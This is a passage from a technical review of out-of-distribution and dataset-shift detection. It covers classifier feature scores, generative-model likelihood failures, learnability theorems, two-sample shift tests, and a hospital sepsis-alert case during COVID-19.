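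A three-class network is easy to criticize because it never had to learn any detail about animals. An ImageNet classifier has to distinguish many dog breeds, so its features should be much richer. To measure how well those features separate familiar objects from unknown ones, Li and colleagues trained an oracle, a linear classifier that learns from the features of pictures labeled as familiar or OOD, and tested it on held-out pictures. A real detector has no OOD examples to learn from, so they treat the oracle's AUROC as the best that any feature-based detector could achieve, and call the shortfall from a perfect score irreducible. They tested four ImageNet networks on three OOD datasets, and the oracle could not fully separate the two groups on the harder datasets.

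The Mahalanobis score did worse than the oracle, largely because it included irrelevant features. A network computes hundreds of features, and only some help to separate a given kind of unknown object from the known classes. To estimate how much the others reduced performance, Li and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to the familiar and OOD features together. They kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the highest AUROC. This improved the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 points on average and, for the two transformers, closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle.

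But a developer can't choose the directions this way without the OOD data, and a choice that suits one dataset may not suit another. With one of the transformers, the 32 directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and plants. The relative Mahalanobis score and ViM are designed to reduce the influence of irrelevant directions using only familiar data, but on the transformers they performed little or no better than the ordinary Mahalanobis score.

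### Uncertain labels and unfamiliar objects

Logit-based scores have another problem, because a network can be uncertain about the label of a familiar picture. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, such as a desk with a keyboard on it, and a good classifier should divide its probability between those classes. Li and colleagues used human annotations from an earlier project to identify these pictures. Average uncertainty was much higher on them than on other familiar pictures, and logit-based scores largely confused them with the unfamiliar pictures in ImageNet-OOD, separating the two groups with an AUROC of only about 60.

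A classifier can also confidently assign an unknown input to a known class. Li and colleagues trained a small network on cars and trucks, and it labelled dogs as trucks with almost the same distribution of confidence as for real trucks. Larger networks make similar mistakes. Logit-based scores from ImageNet classifiers were about as good as guessing at detecting pictures of striped textures. Softmax confidence had an average FPR@95 of 66.5% across 14 networks and three OOD datasets.

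They found the same weakness in BART, a language model trained to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Its accuracy on familiar data was 96%. A threshold set to accept 95% of familiar sentence pairs also accepted 95% to 96% of pairs based on image captions, so the scores provided no information about where a pair came from. Accepting the caption pairs is a less serious failure because they have the same three possible labels, which makes this a covariate shift, and most developers would want the model to answer. The threshold also accepted 83% to 88% of pairs made from a question-answering dataset.

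Confusion with label uncertainty affects some detectors much more than others. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 21 detectors on 56 networks and tested whether they could tell OOD pictures from familiar pictures that the network had misclassified. Confidence-based scores did much worse at this than at telling OOD pictures from familiar pictures in general. NNGuide and GRAM, two detectors that use richer information from the features, did almost as well on both. Overlapping features are the more general problem, because logits are computed from features and can't separate two inputs whose features are the same.

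### What the proposed remedies did

Outlier exposure adds a term for OOD examples to the usual training loss:

L = average ℓ(f(x), y) + α · average ℓ(f(x′), u)

where ℓ is the usual classification loss, x a familiar picture with label y, x′ an outlier, u the even distribution over the classes, and α the weight given to the outliers. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 in this way, with α = 0.5. Compared with ordinary training, it detected new classes better on most test datasets, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers used in training.

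However, outlier exposure also reduced accuracy on familiar pictures, and reduced it by over 10% on pictures of the known classes that came from other sources or had added noise and blur. A likely reason is that a network trained to be uncertain about a wide range of unusual pictures also becomes uncertain about unusual pictures of known classes, such as cats. Outlier exposure can therefore do more harm than good for a developer who mainly wants the classifier to cope with covariate shift.

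Another remedy is to add an "unknown" class. Li and colleagues trained a network to classify keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unknown class, and tested it on the other classes of CIFAR-100. It classified bottles and cans as unknown, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups.

Two classes are a very small sample of everything unknown, and a developer would use many more. Lee and Kang provide some evidence that variety helps. As they added more OOD datasets to a detector's training data, the drop in performance on a new dataset kept shrinking, up to the last dataset they added. But Li and colleagues doubt that developers can collect representative examples for uses such as self-driving cars, where each unknown object may differ from the last.

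Ensembles and Bayesian methods estimate epistemic uncertainty. A Bayesian method keeps a distribution over possible network weights and measures how much the predictions vary. Li and colleagues object that this is still uncertainty about the label. It also shrinks as training data from the known classes grows, although unknown objects remain just as unknown. To demonstrate this, they trained a Bayesian final layer on the features of an ImageNet network to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks. With more training data, OOD detection got worse and approached that of an ordinary network.

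This experiment is weaker evidence against ensembles of full networks. With fixed features, more data can determine the weights of a final linear layer, and therefore its output on every input. Full networks can learn different features, so they may agree on every familiar picture and still disagree on an unfamiliar one. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens.

Combining features with logits gave mixed results. Adding the Mahalanobis and softmax scores together improved detection of textures for some networks, but had no clear advantage on plants or ImageNet-OOD. (Li and colleagues also reject generative models, for reasons specific to those models.)

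Scale helped more than the other remedies. On ImageNet-OOD, the four logit-based scores had an FPR@95 of 77% to 82% with ResNet-50 and 45% to 56% with ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data. Even with the larger network, the oracle's AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect, and the best of six ordinary detectors did worse than the oracle.

Pretraining may help partly because it exposes networks to the supposedly unknown objects. Li and colleagues compared 54 networks and found that AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose sharply for those pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the catalogue from which that test set is drawn. More recent networks still miss unknown objects. Even DINOv3 accepted most of those that Rozumnyi and colleagues found in ImageNet's own validation set.

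### Whether the remaining error is irreducible

The remaining 5 points may still be recoverable. The oracle is linear, so it can only separate the two groups with a flat boundary, and a curved boundary might do better. The Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores have curved boundaries, so the oracle is not strictly an upper limit for them. The oracle also uses only the last layer of features, and earlier layers may contain information that the last one has lost.

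The restriction to linear boundaries may matter little in practice. Lee and Kang fitted both a linear map and a small neural network to the features of ImageNet classifiers, using OOD data from the test dataset, and the network's AUROC was only 0.2 points higher. But the linear map's AUROC was already close to 100, which left little room for improvement, so the result might differ on harder data.

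The oracle may also be too optimistic, because it trains and tests on pictures from the same OOD dataset, a procedure that Lee and Kang found to overstate performance on new datasets. A detector that has to work on every kind of unknown object therefore cannot close the whole gap between ordinary detectors and the oracle. The 5 points are best understood as an estimate of what a linear classifier misses in one layer when it is given examples of the objects it has to find.

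The gap between a classifier trained with OOD examples and a detector trained without them also appears in other kinds of data. Balachandran measured it in 19 settings, with three network architectures and seven datasets, after removing the contamination that had distorted the earlier results. A linear classifier trained on labeled familiar and OOD data reached an AUROC of 87 to 100, and no detector fitted only on familiar data closed the gap. In the hardest case, where the new class was newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, the detectors scored 51 to 60 and the classifier scored 88.

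Another reply to Li and colleagues is that detectors often work. On the OpenOOD benchmark, the best of them caught most far-OOD pictures. This result is compatible with the argument, which explains why detectors miss some unknown objects but not how many they miss. It does count against the stronger conclusion that the approach is "fundamentally flawed". A detector that catches most road maps and teapots may be worth having in a pet-photo app even if it misses every wolf. Its value depends on which unknown objects users are likely to upload, which a benchmark score doesn't measure.

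### Detecting the model's own failures

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue, like Jaeger and colleagues, that researchers should test whether a detector catches wrong predictions rather than out-of-distribution inputs. They call this task out-of-model-scope detection, where a model's scope is the set of inputs on which it is correct.

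One advantage of trying to detect wrong predictions, rather than out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, is that the target is well defined. Guérin and colleagues made a classifier's test pictures progressively brighter, and its accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. There is no obvious point at which the brighter pictures become OOD, but each prediction is either right or wrong.

They then asked how safe a system would be with a perfect OOD detector, which they could simulate because they knew where each picture came from. The tests covered 27 OOD datasets and two network architectures. For datasets of new classes, the perfect detector caught less than 93% of the classifier's errors in the median case, because it accepted every familiar picture the classifier had mislabelled. When the OOD data were altered pictures of known classes, it missed more errors and also rejected many altered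 pictures that the classifier had labelled correctly.

The 93% figure depends heavily on how common unknown objects are. Suppose a classifier mislabels 8% of familiar pictures and receives 10,000 familiar pictures and 10,000 unknown objects. It makes 10,800 errors, and a perfect OOD detector catches 10,000 of them, or 93%. With only 100 unknown objects, it makes 900 errors and the detector catches 100, or 11%. In many applications, unknown objects are much rarer than in a benchmark, so OOD detection alone would catch only a small share of the errors.

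Which detector looks best also depends on whether the target is classifier errors or OOD inputs. Guérin and colleagues compared six detectors, including Outside-the-Box, which accepts an input only if its features fall within ranges observed in training. Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of errors but not the largest share of OOD inputs. Fitting a simple version only on training pictures that the classifier labelled correctly raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77% and barely changed the share of alarms that were correct.

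Trying to detect a network's failures instead of unknown objects doesn't avoid the problem that Li and colleagues describe. If a network that never learned the class "dog" confidently labels a dog as a truck, the dog is an unknown object and the label is a failure. A detector that relies on the network's features or confidence will miss the error whichever of the two it is meant to detect. Guérin and colleagues themselves recommend including OOD inputs when testing failure detectors, which few researchers did at the time.

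Detecting unfamiliar inputs can also be useful before anything has gone wrong. *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023) gave a robot both an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector and a failure detector. The first identified unfamiliar situations that could lead to failure later, and the second detected small but critical changes that the first missed. The robot performed better with both than with either alone.

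### When OOD detection can be learned

The experiments so far concern particular networks and scores. Researchers have also studied whether any algorithm could learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone. Fang, Li and colleagues proved several impossibility results in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), which won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extended the theory to AUROC.

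In this theory, detection is learnable if one algorithm gets as close as we like to the lowest possible error as the number of familiar examples grows. It has to do so for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions in some specified set, without examples from the unfamiliar one. A necessary condition is

inf R(h) = (1 − α) · inf R_in(h) + α · inf R_out(h)

where h is a rule that the algorithm could choose, R_in(h) is its error on familiar inputs, R_out(h) its error on unfamiliar ones, α the share of unfamiliar inputs and R(h) the overall error. "Inf" means the lowest value that any available rule can reach. On the right-hand side, the best rule for familiar inputs and the best rule for unfamiliar inputs can be different. The condition therefore requires a single rule that does as well on both as two specialised rules would.

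This fails when the distributions overlap, so the same input can come from either. The right-hand side can be zero, because rejecting everything gives no errors on unfamiliar inputs and a perfect classifier that accepts everything gives none on familiar inputs. But any single rule must accept or reject the shared inputs and will sometimes be wrong, so the left-hand side is above zero. The best compromise depends on α, which the algorithm can't learn from familiar data.

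Detection can be unlearnable even when the distributions of known and unknown classes do not overlap. For fully connected neural networks, Fang and colleagues proved that detection is learnable for all non-overlapping distributions only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet this condition, but there are 256 to the power of 3,072 possible colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. The theory also requires a set of rules flexible enough to divide the possible inputs in almost any way, so the positive result offers little practical reassurance.

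Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, give a simple reason why unfamiliar inputs are hard to detect. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the only unfamiliar input is one particular number in that range. However many familiar examples the algorithm receives, infinitely many numbers remain unseen, and it can't identify the unfamiliar one among them. If it accepts all unseen numbers, it misses the unfamiliar input, and if it rejects them all, it rejects almost everything familiar. Garov and Chaudhuri used a construction of this kind to disprove a conjecture by Fang and colleagues about when detection is learnable.

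Relaxing the definition of learnability also gave more positive results. Under uniform learnability, the number of examples needed for a given accuracy has a limit that holds for every distribution in the set. Under non-uniform learnability, the algorithm always reaches that accuracy with enough examples, but the number needed can depend on the distribution and has no common limit.

| Assumption | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
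|---|---|---|
| Familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap | No | No |
| They are separated by more than a known distance | Yes | If the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| They do not overlap, and one of the two distributions has a smooth density | Yes | If the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| They do not overlap, and the familiar region is convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
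| As in the previous row, and the familiar distribution has a density | Yes | No |

(A region is convex if every point on a straight line between two of its points also belongs to it.)

If the distributions are separated, so that every unfamiliar input is more than a distance τ from every familiar one, the algorithm can accept anything within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and more examples let it accept more of the familiar ones. This is the nearest-neighbour score with k = 1 and a threshold of τ. Fang and colleagues likewise found that far-OOD detection is learnable under suitable conditions, including with nearest neighbours, but left near-OOD detection as an open question. The result for smooth densities partly answers that question, since it allows familiar and unfamiliar inputs to be arbitrarily close as long as they don't overlap.

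These theorems cover the worst case in each set of distributions, so an impossibility result doesn't mean that a detector will fail on a particular dataset. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may succeed in practice because real data have helpful properties, such as a gap between the groups.

A detector that uses a classifier's features, however, needs a gap between the features of known and unknown classes. In the network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, the dogs had almost the same features as the cats, even though no picture of a dog is also a picture of a cat. More pictures of cats would cover the cat region more completely, but the nearest-neighbour algorithm would still accept most of the dogs.

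## Image models that rate unfamiliar pictures as more likely

A classifier learns only what separates its classes, whereas a generative model learns a probability density p(x) over all possible pictures. A developer can train a generative model without labels and flag any picture whose density falls below a threshold. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) traces this idea to a 1994 proposal by Christopher Bishop. The method relies on pictures unlike the training data having a low density, but some have a higher density than the training data. This failure was found when generative models became good enough to try the method on photographs, which took a long time.

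### House numbers and photographs

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, whose small photographs show animals and vehicles. They then computed the likelihood (here, the density) of CIFAR-10 test pictures and of pictures from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Glow is a normalizing flow, a network that converts a picture x reversibly into a list of numbers z. The training pushes z to resemble random draws from a standard Gaussian distribution, whose density is known, so the density of the picture follows exactly:

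log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det ∂z/∂x|

The last term measures how much the network stretches the space around x. Researchers usually report the result in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the picture. A lower figure means a higher likelihood.

| Training data | Test pictures | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN house numbers | 2.389 |
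| FashionMNIST (clothing) | FashionMNIST | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.833 |

The gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN was 1.075 bits per value, and each picture has 3,072 values. The model therefore gave a typical SVHN house number a density about 2 to the power of 3,300 times that of a typical CIFAR-10 test picture.

The whole range of SVHN likelihoods was higher, so the result did not come from a few odd pictures. Two other kinds of generative model behaved the same way: PixelCNN, which predicts a picture one pixel at a time, and a variational autoencoder, which compresses a picture and reconstructs it. The gap was present throughout training, and averaging five separately trained Glow models did not remove it. However, a model trained on SVHN house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 pictures a higher likelihood.

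### Density is not probability

The model trained on CIFAR-10 never generated anything that looked like a house number, even though it assigned house numbers a high likelihood. This is possible because in high dimensions a point can have a very high density and still almost never occur.

In a Gaussian distribution with 3,072 independent dimensions, each with mean 0 and variance 1, the log density at distance r from the centre is a constant minus r²/2, so the density is highest at the centre. But r² is the sum of 3,072 squared values that average 1 each, so samples lie about √3,072, or 55.4, from the centre, and almost all are within 3 of that distance. The density at the centre is e¹⁵³⁶ times the density at that distance, but samples almost never fall near the centre because the region around it has so little volume. Halving the radius of a ball in 3,072 dimensions divides its volume by 2³⁰⁷².

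A model's typical set is the region that contains nearly all of its samples. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggested that images of house numbers have a high density under the model but lie outside its typical set, as the centre of a high-dimensional Gaussian does.

### Simple pictures score high

The Gaussian example shows how this can happen, but not why it happens with house numbers. The 2018 paper by Nalisnick and colleagues offers a partial explanation. SVHN and CIFAR-10 pictures have similar average pixel values, but SVHN varies less around them, so its pictures lie closer to the middle of the distribution. For a simplified version of Glow, an approximate calculation predicts that such data will have a higher likelihood whatever the network's weights are. It also predicts that making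 pictures greyer will raise their likelihood, and this proved correct.

*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) reports that simpler images tend to get higher likelihoods. Under a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, single-colour pictures had the highest likelihood of all the datasets tested, and random noise had the lowest. Averaging the noise over larger and larger blocks, which made it simpler, raised its likelihood at each step. Across the datasets, likelihood and compressed file size had a correlation below −0.9. Ranking the pictures by compressed file size, smallest first, would therefore give almost the same order as ranking them by likelihood, even though a general-purpose compressor is not trained on CIFAR-10.

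This suggests that much of what the models learn applies to any picture. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* similarly concludes that flows learn how neighbouring pixels are related, and that these relations are not specific to the training images.

### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that low density would be an unreliable sign of an anomaly even if the model were perfect. Density is probability per unit of space, so a reversible change of coordinates that stretches or squeezes the space also changes the density.

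Suppose familiar inputs are numbers x between 0 and 1 with density 2x. The density is 1.8 at 0.9 and 0.2 at 0.1, so a detector that flags low-density inputs would flag 0.1 first. If we store each number as its fourth power, which loses no information, the densities at those two inputs become about 0.6 and 50, and the detector would flag 0.9 first. If we store the squares instead, every input has a density of 1 and the detector can't rank them. Le Lan and Dinh show that, under weak assumptions, a suitable change of coordinates can make any distribution uniform or give its points whatever densities we choose.

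This can't be the whole explanation for the SVHN result. PixelCNN also rated the SVHN images as more likely, even though it gives probabilities for discrete pixel values, and relabelling those values would leave the probabilities unchanged.

### The model or the method

In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) attribute the problem to errors in the models' density estimates. They argue that if house numbers had a high density under the true CIFAR-10 distribution, the process that produced CIFAR-10 could also produce house numbers. They find it more plausible that the true density is zero and the model's estimate is wrong.

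A tiny error can make a model rate unfamiliar pictures as more likely than familiar ones. In one example, there are 1,000,000 equally likely familiar pictures and 10,000 unfamiliar ones that should have zero probability. If a model wrongly assigns 1% of the total probability to the unfamiliar pictures, spread evenly, each has a probability of 0.000001, slightly more than the 0.00000099 left for each familiar picture. The average log-likelihood of familiar pictures falls only from −13.816 to −13.826, and 99% of the pictures the model generates are still familiar. With only 100 unfamiliar pictures, misplacing 0.01% of the probability would be enough to rate them as more likely.

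The disagreement with Le Lan and Dinh is over their assumption that every possible input has nonzero density under the true distribution. If house numbers have zero density, no change of coordinates can make it positive, and a perfect density model would detect them all. Zhang and colleagues concede that nobody can test this assumption for real pictures. But they trained a PixelCNN++ model directly to lower the density of unfamiliar pictures, and it could still give familiar pictures a high likelihood. Better solutions therefore exist within the same kind of model, but ordinary training doesn't find them.

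### The best density model is not the best detector

When familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, a worse density model can be a better detector. Li and colleagues show this with familiar data from N(0,1), a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and unfamiliar data from N(2,1). The developer models the familiar data as N(μ,1) and flags inputs far from μ, where the density is low.

For this example, AUROC has an exact formula. Let X be a familiar input and Y an OOD one. The detector ranks them correctly when |Y − μ| > |X − μ|, which happens when Y − X and Y + X − 2μ have the same sign. These two quantities are independent, with means of 2 and 2 − 2μ and a variance of 2. If Φ is the cumulative distribution function of N(0,1), a = Φ(√2) and b = Φ(√2(1 − μ)), then

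AUROC = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

The error of the density model, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, is μ²/2.

| μ | Error of the density model | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 50.0 |
| 0 | 0 | 85.5 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 91.9 |
| −3 | 4.5 | 92.1 |

The model with μ = 0 fits the familiar data perfectly but is not the best detector. It flags an input of −3 as strange, although that input is even less likely under the OOD distribution. The best possible score is the ratio of the OOD density to the familiar density, whose logarithm is 2x − 2, so the best detector flags large values of x. The model's ranking approaches this one as μ goes to minus infinity. The models with μ = 1 and μ = −1 fit the familiar data equally badly, but the first detects OOD inputs no better than guessing, while the second is nearly optimal.

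A developer can only improve on the perfect density model by knowing something about the OOD data, so the example isn't a reason to prefer bad models. If the OOD data came from N(−2,1) instead, the AUROC would still be 85.5 with μ = 0, but it would fall to about 8 with μ far below zero.

Li and colleagues saw similar effects in real networks. They fitted a Gaussian density model to the features of an ImageNet classifier. As they made the density model's covariance matrix less accurate, it got steadily better at detecting ImageNet-OOD pictures. Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on pictures by treating one Glow model as the true distribution. They briefly trained a second Glow model on samples from the first, and it detected photographs of faces with an AUROC of 98, compared with 96 for the true density.

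Accuracy can also hurt detection because a density model learns differences that a developer may not care about. Li and colleagues imagine training data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A model that learns the frequency of each breed will typically rate any dog as about 100 times less likely than any cat, which does not help to find animals that are neither.

### Typicality tests

Typicality tests flag inputs whose likelihood is unusually high as well as those whose likelihood is unusually low. The 2019 test by Nalisnick and colleagues takes a batch of M inputs and flags it if

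| (1/M) Σ −log p(x) − H | > ε

where H is the average of −log p(x) on the training data. The developer sets ε by repeatedly drawing batches of familiar pictures kept out of training. The test assumes that the average likelihood of unfamiliar data differs from that of familiar data, in either direction.

With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test caught 42% of SVHN batches of two pictures and all SVHN batches of ten, while wrongly flagging 1% of familiar batches. But it caught only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 pictures in each. With Glow trained on faces, the likelihoods of faces and CIFAR pictures overlapped almost completely, so the test could not separate them. The test also needs batches, but many systems have to decide about one input at a time.

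What counts as typical is also open to dispute, because it depends on the measure used. Li and colleagues return to the centre of the high-dimensional Gaussian. This point is highly atypical in its distance from the centre, which is 0 when most samples are about 55 away, but perfectly typical in the average of its coordinates, which is close to 0 for nearly every sample. Zhang and colleagues suggest that typicality tests work instead because they catch pictures to which a faulty model has given too high a density.

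### Likelihood ratios and complexity corrections

*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) divides an input into a background and a meaningful part. Ren, Liu and colleagues encountered the problem in bacterial DNA, where likelihood separated known from unknown classes with an AUROC of only 62.6. Likelihood depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C in a sequence, which is a poor indicator of which bacterium the sequence came from.

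Their remedy is to train a second model on the same data after randomly replacing some of the letters or pixel values, usually 10% to 20%. The score is

log p(x) − log p₀(x)

where p₀ is the density from the second model, and a low score suggests an unfamiliar input. The method assumes that the replacements destroy the meaningful part but leave the background statistics intact, and that both models learn the background equally well. If so, the background cancels out. The developer also has to choose the replacement rate, with the help of other OOD data or simulated examples.

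Serrà and colleagues use a file compressor in place of the second model. Their OOD score is

S = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

where L(x) is the compressed size and both terms are in bits per dimension. A picture gets a high score if the compressor encodes it more efficiently than the model does. This assumes that the compressor is a fair stand-in for pictures in general. The table shows AUROC for Glow trained on CIFAR-10.

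| Unfamiliar pictures | Likelihood alone | Corrected for complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Single colours | 2.4 | 100.0 |
| SVHN | 8.3 | 95.0 |
| Traffic signs | 60.9 | 93.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.2 | 73.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3 | 71.6 |

The correction solves the SVHN problem but helps much less with pictures that resemble the training data. Even the score of 73.6 for CIFAR-100 is inflated, because it compares them with CIFAR-10 pictures that the model had trained on. New CIFAR-10 pictures, which are not OOD, scored 61.8 by the same measure. With PixelCNN++, the corrected score for CIFAR-100 was only 53.5.

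Andi Zhang argues in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) that likelihood ratios are the principled method and not just a fix. On this view, the methods differ mainly in the second distribution in the ratio, which amounts to a guess about what unfamiliar inputs look like.

### Why no test catches everything

Some guess of this kind is unavoidable. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath proved that for any score computed from a single input, as long as different inputs can share a score, some other distribution of inputs produces exactly the same distribution of scores as the familiar data. Against that distribution, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of familiar inputs catches only 5% of unfamiliar ones. The result holds even if the developer knows the familiar distribution perfectly.

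They illustrate the result with a two-dimensional Gaussian, whose density depends only on the distance from the centre. Suppose every sample is moved onto a diagonal line through the centre without changing its distance from the centre. The new data look very different, but their densities under the original Gaussian have the same distribution as before, so neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can detect the change. A score that measured distance from the diagonal would detect it easily, but would fail against some other distribution. Like the theorems on learnability, this result concerns the worst case, but it means that comparing detectors is informative only once researchers have specified which unfamiliar inputs matter.

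### Diffusion models and recent work

Diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures, generate far better images than Glow did, but the problem remains. A model's error in removing noise gives an approximate likelihood, which can serve as an OOD score. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found that this likelihood also depends strongly on a picture's complexity, especially at low noise levels, and proposed another complexity correction. Li and colleagues tested a Diffusion Transformer trained on ImageNet. It detected plants as OOD reasonably well but failed badly on textures, which it could often reconstruct accurately without having trained on them.

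These scores rely on familiar and unfamiliar pictures differing at the noise level the developer chooses. *TASTE* (2026), which combines a diffusion model with a classifier, uses level 50 of 1,000. Lower levels gave unstable estimates, and higher levels preserve less information about the data. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also found that results depend on the noise level. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, one of its density scores had an FPR@95 of 64% on near-OOD pictures, 57% on far-OOD pictures and 54% on SVHN.

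Some researchers are still trying to repair likelihood scores for flows, as in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026). Others have moved away from a single overall likelihood. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) converts each picture back into the noise from which a flow would generate it, and tests whether the result looks like ordinary noise. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) argues that the earlier repairs all reduce the model's output to one or a few numbers. Its method keeps the likelihoods computed at many points inside the model. However, it judges batches of pictures, so it doesn't help a system that has to accept or reject a single one.

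## Hospital models in the pandemic: detecting shift across many inputs

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off an AI model that alerted staff to patients who might have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to an infection. Epic Systems, a patient-records software company, had developed the model, and many US hospitals used it. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, write that changes in the hospital's patients during the COVID-19 pandemic had caused spurious alerts. The new virus also caused fevers, so a fever no longer indicated the same risk of bacterial sepsis.

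A feverish patient is an ordinary input for a sepsis model, so an OOD detector that judges one patient at a time could easily miss a rise in the share of such patients. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports that the University of Michigan's hospital paused its sepsis alerts three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission because nurses had complained that there were too many. Across 24 hospitals in four health systems, the study found that the share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it. Over the same period, the number of patients fell by 35% while the number of alerts rose by 43%.

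These figures don't show that the extra alerts were wrong, because Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy. They also point out that hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. The model also had problems not specific to the pandemic. The review *From Algorithm to Bedside* cites a test at a large academic hospital in which its AUROC was only 0.63 and it missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis. The Michigan case is therefore clear evidence that the model's output changed, but weaker evidence of how much that change reduced its accuracy.

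### Comparing two batches of data

For a single number, such as a patient's age, a standard two-sample test is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test. Its statistic is

D = max |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

where F(z) is the share of a batch with a value of z or less. If 40% of last year's patients were 50 or younger, compared with 45% of this month's, and the gap is no larger at any other age, D is 0.05.

Two batches from the same distribution also differ a little by chance. At the 5% significance level, the test raises an alarm when D exceeds about

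1.36 · √(1/n + 1/m)

where n and m are the sizes of the batches. Chance alone pushes D above this threshold in 5% of comparisons. With 100 patients in each batch, the threshold is about 0.19, so the test will usually miss a true difference of 0.05. With 10,000 in each, it is about 0.019, and the test will almost always flag the same difference. Whether the difference makes the model less accurate doesn't enter into the calculation. A large hospital will therefore get alarms about harmless changes, while a small one may miss harmful ones.

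An image has thousands of pixel values, so developers usually reduce each image to a shorter list of numbers before testing. They can use principal component analysis, an autoencoder (a network that compresses images) or the probabilities from the classifier they want to monitor. They can then run a KS test on each number. Every extra test adds another chance of a false alarm, so they divide the significance level by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction). With 32 numbers per image, the thresholds in the example rise from 0.19 to about 0.27 and from 0.019 to about 0.027.

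Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the numbers at once. It uses a similarity k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/σ), which is close to 1 for two similar images and close to 0 for two very different ones:

MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 · average k(old, new)

Suppose images have an average similarity of 0.6 to others in their own batch and 0.5 to those in the other batch. Then MMD² is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.2. To test whether chance could explain this, the developer shuffles the images between the two batches many times and counts how often MMD² is at least 0.2.

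A third option is a domain classifier, which learns to tell old data from new. The developer trains it on half of each batch and tests it on the rest. If it does significantly better than guessing, the batches differ. A person can then examine the images that it most confidently assigns to the new batch.

### Detection rates in *Failing Loudly*

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, made the first broad comparison of these combinations on images. They altered test sets from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 in ways such as adding noise, rotating and shifting the images, and removing examples of one class. They measured how often each method detected the change at the 5% significance level.

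| Method | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| KS tests on the classifier's probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on an untrained autoencoder's output | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Domain classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

KS tests on the classifier's probabilities did best overall, and they are convenient because a deployed classifier already computes those probabilities. The size of the shift mattered more than the choice of method. These tests detected 54% of large shifts with 20 images, but needed 10,000 images to detect the same share of small shifts.

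Some of the shifts the tests detected were harmless. In a dataset of objects photographed from all sides, Rabanser and colleagues used half of the viewing angles as old data and the other half as new. The tests detected a clear shift, but the classifier was just as accurate on the new angles. The tests even detected a shift between the original training and test images of MNIST, which researchers had assumed were split at random. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right than those in the test set, a difference that is also harmless.

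To separate harmful from harmless shifts, Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the images that the domain classifier most confidently assigns to the new batch and checking the model's accuracy on them. This required labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the images. But someone must still be able to label those images correctly, and the model's accuracy on the most unusual images may underestimate its accuracy on the whole batch.

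### Chest X-rays during the first wave

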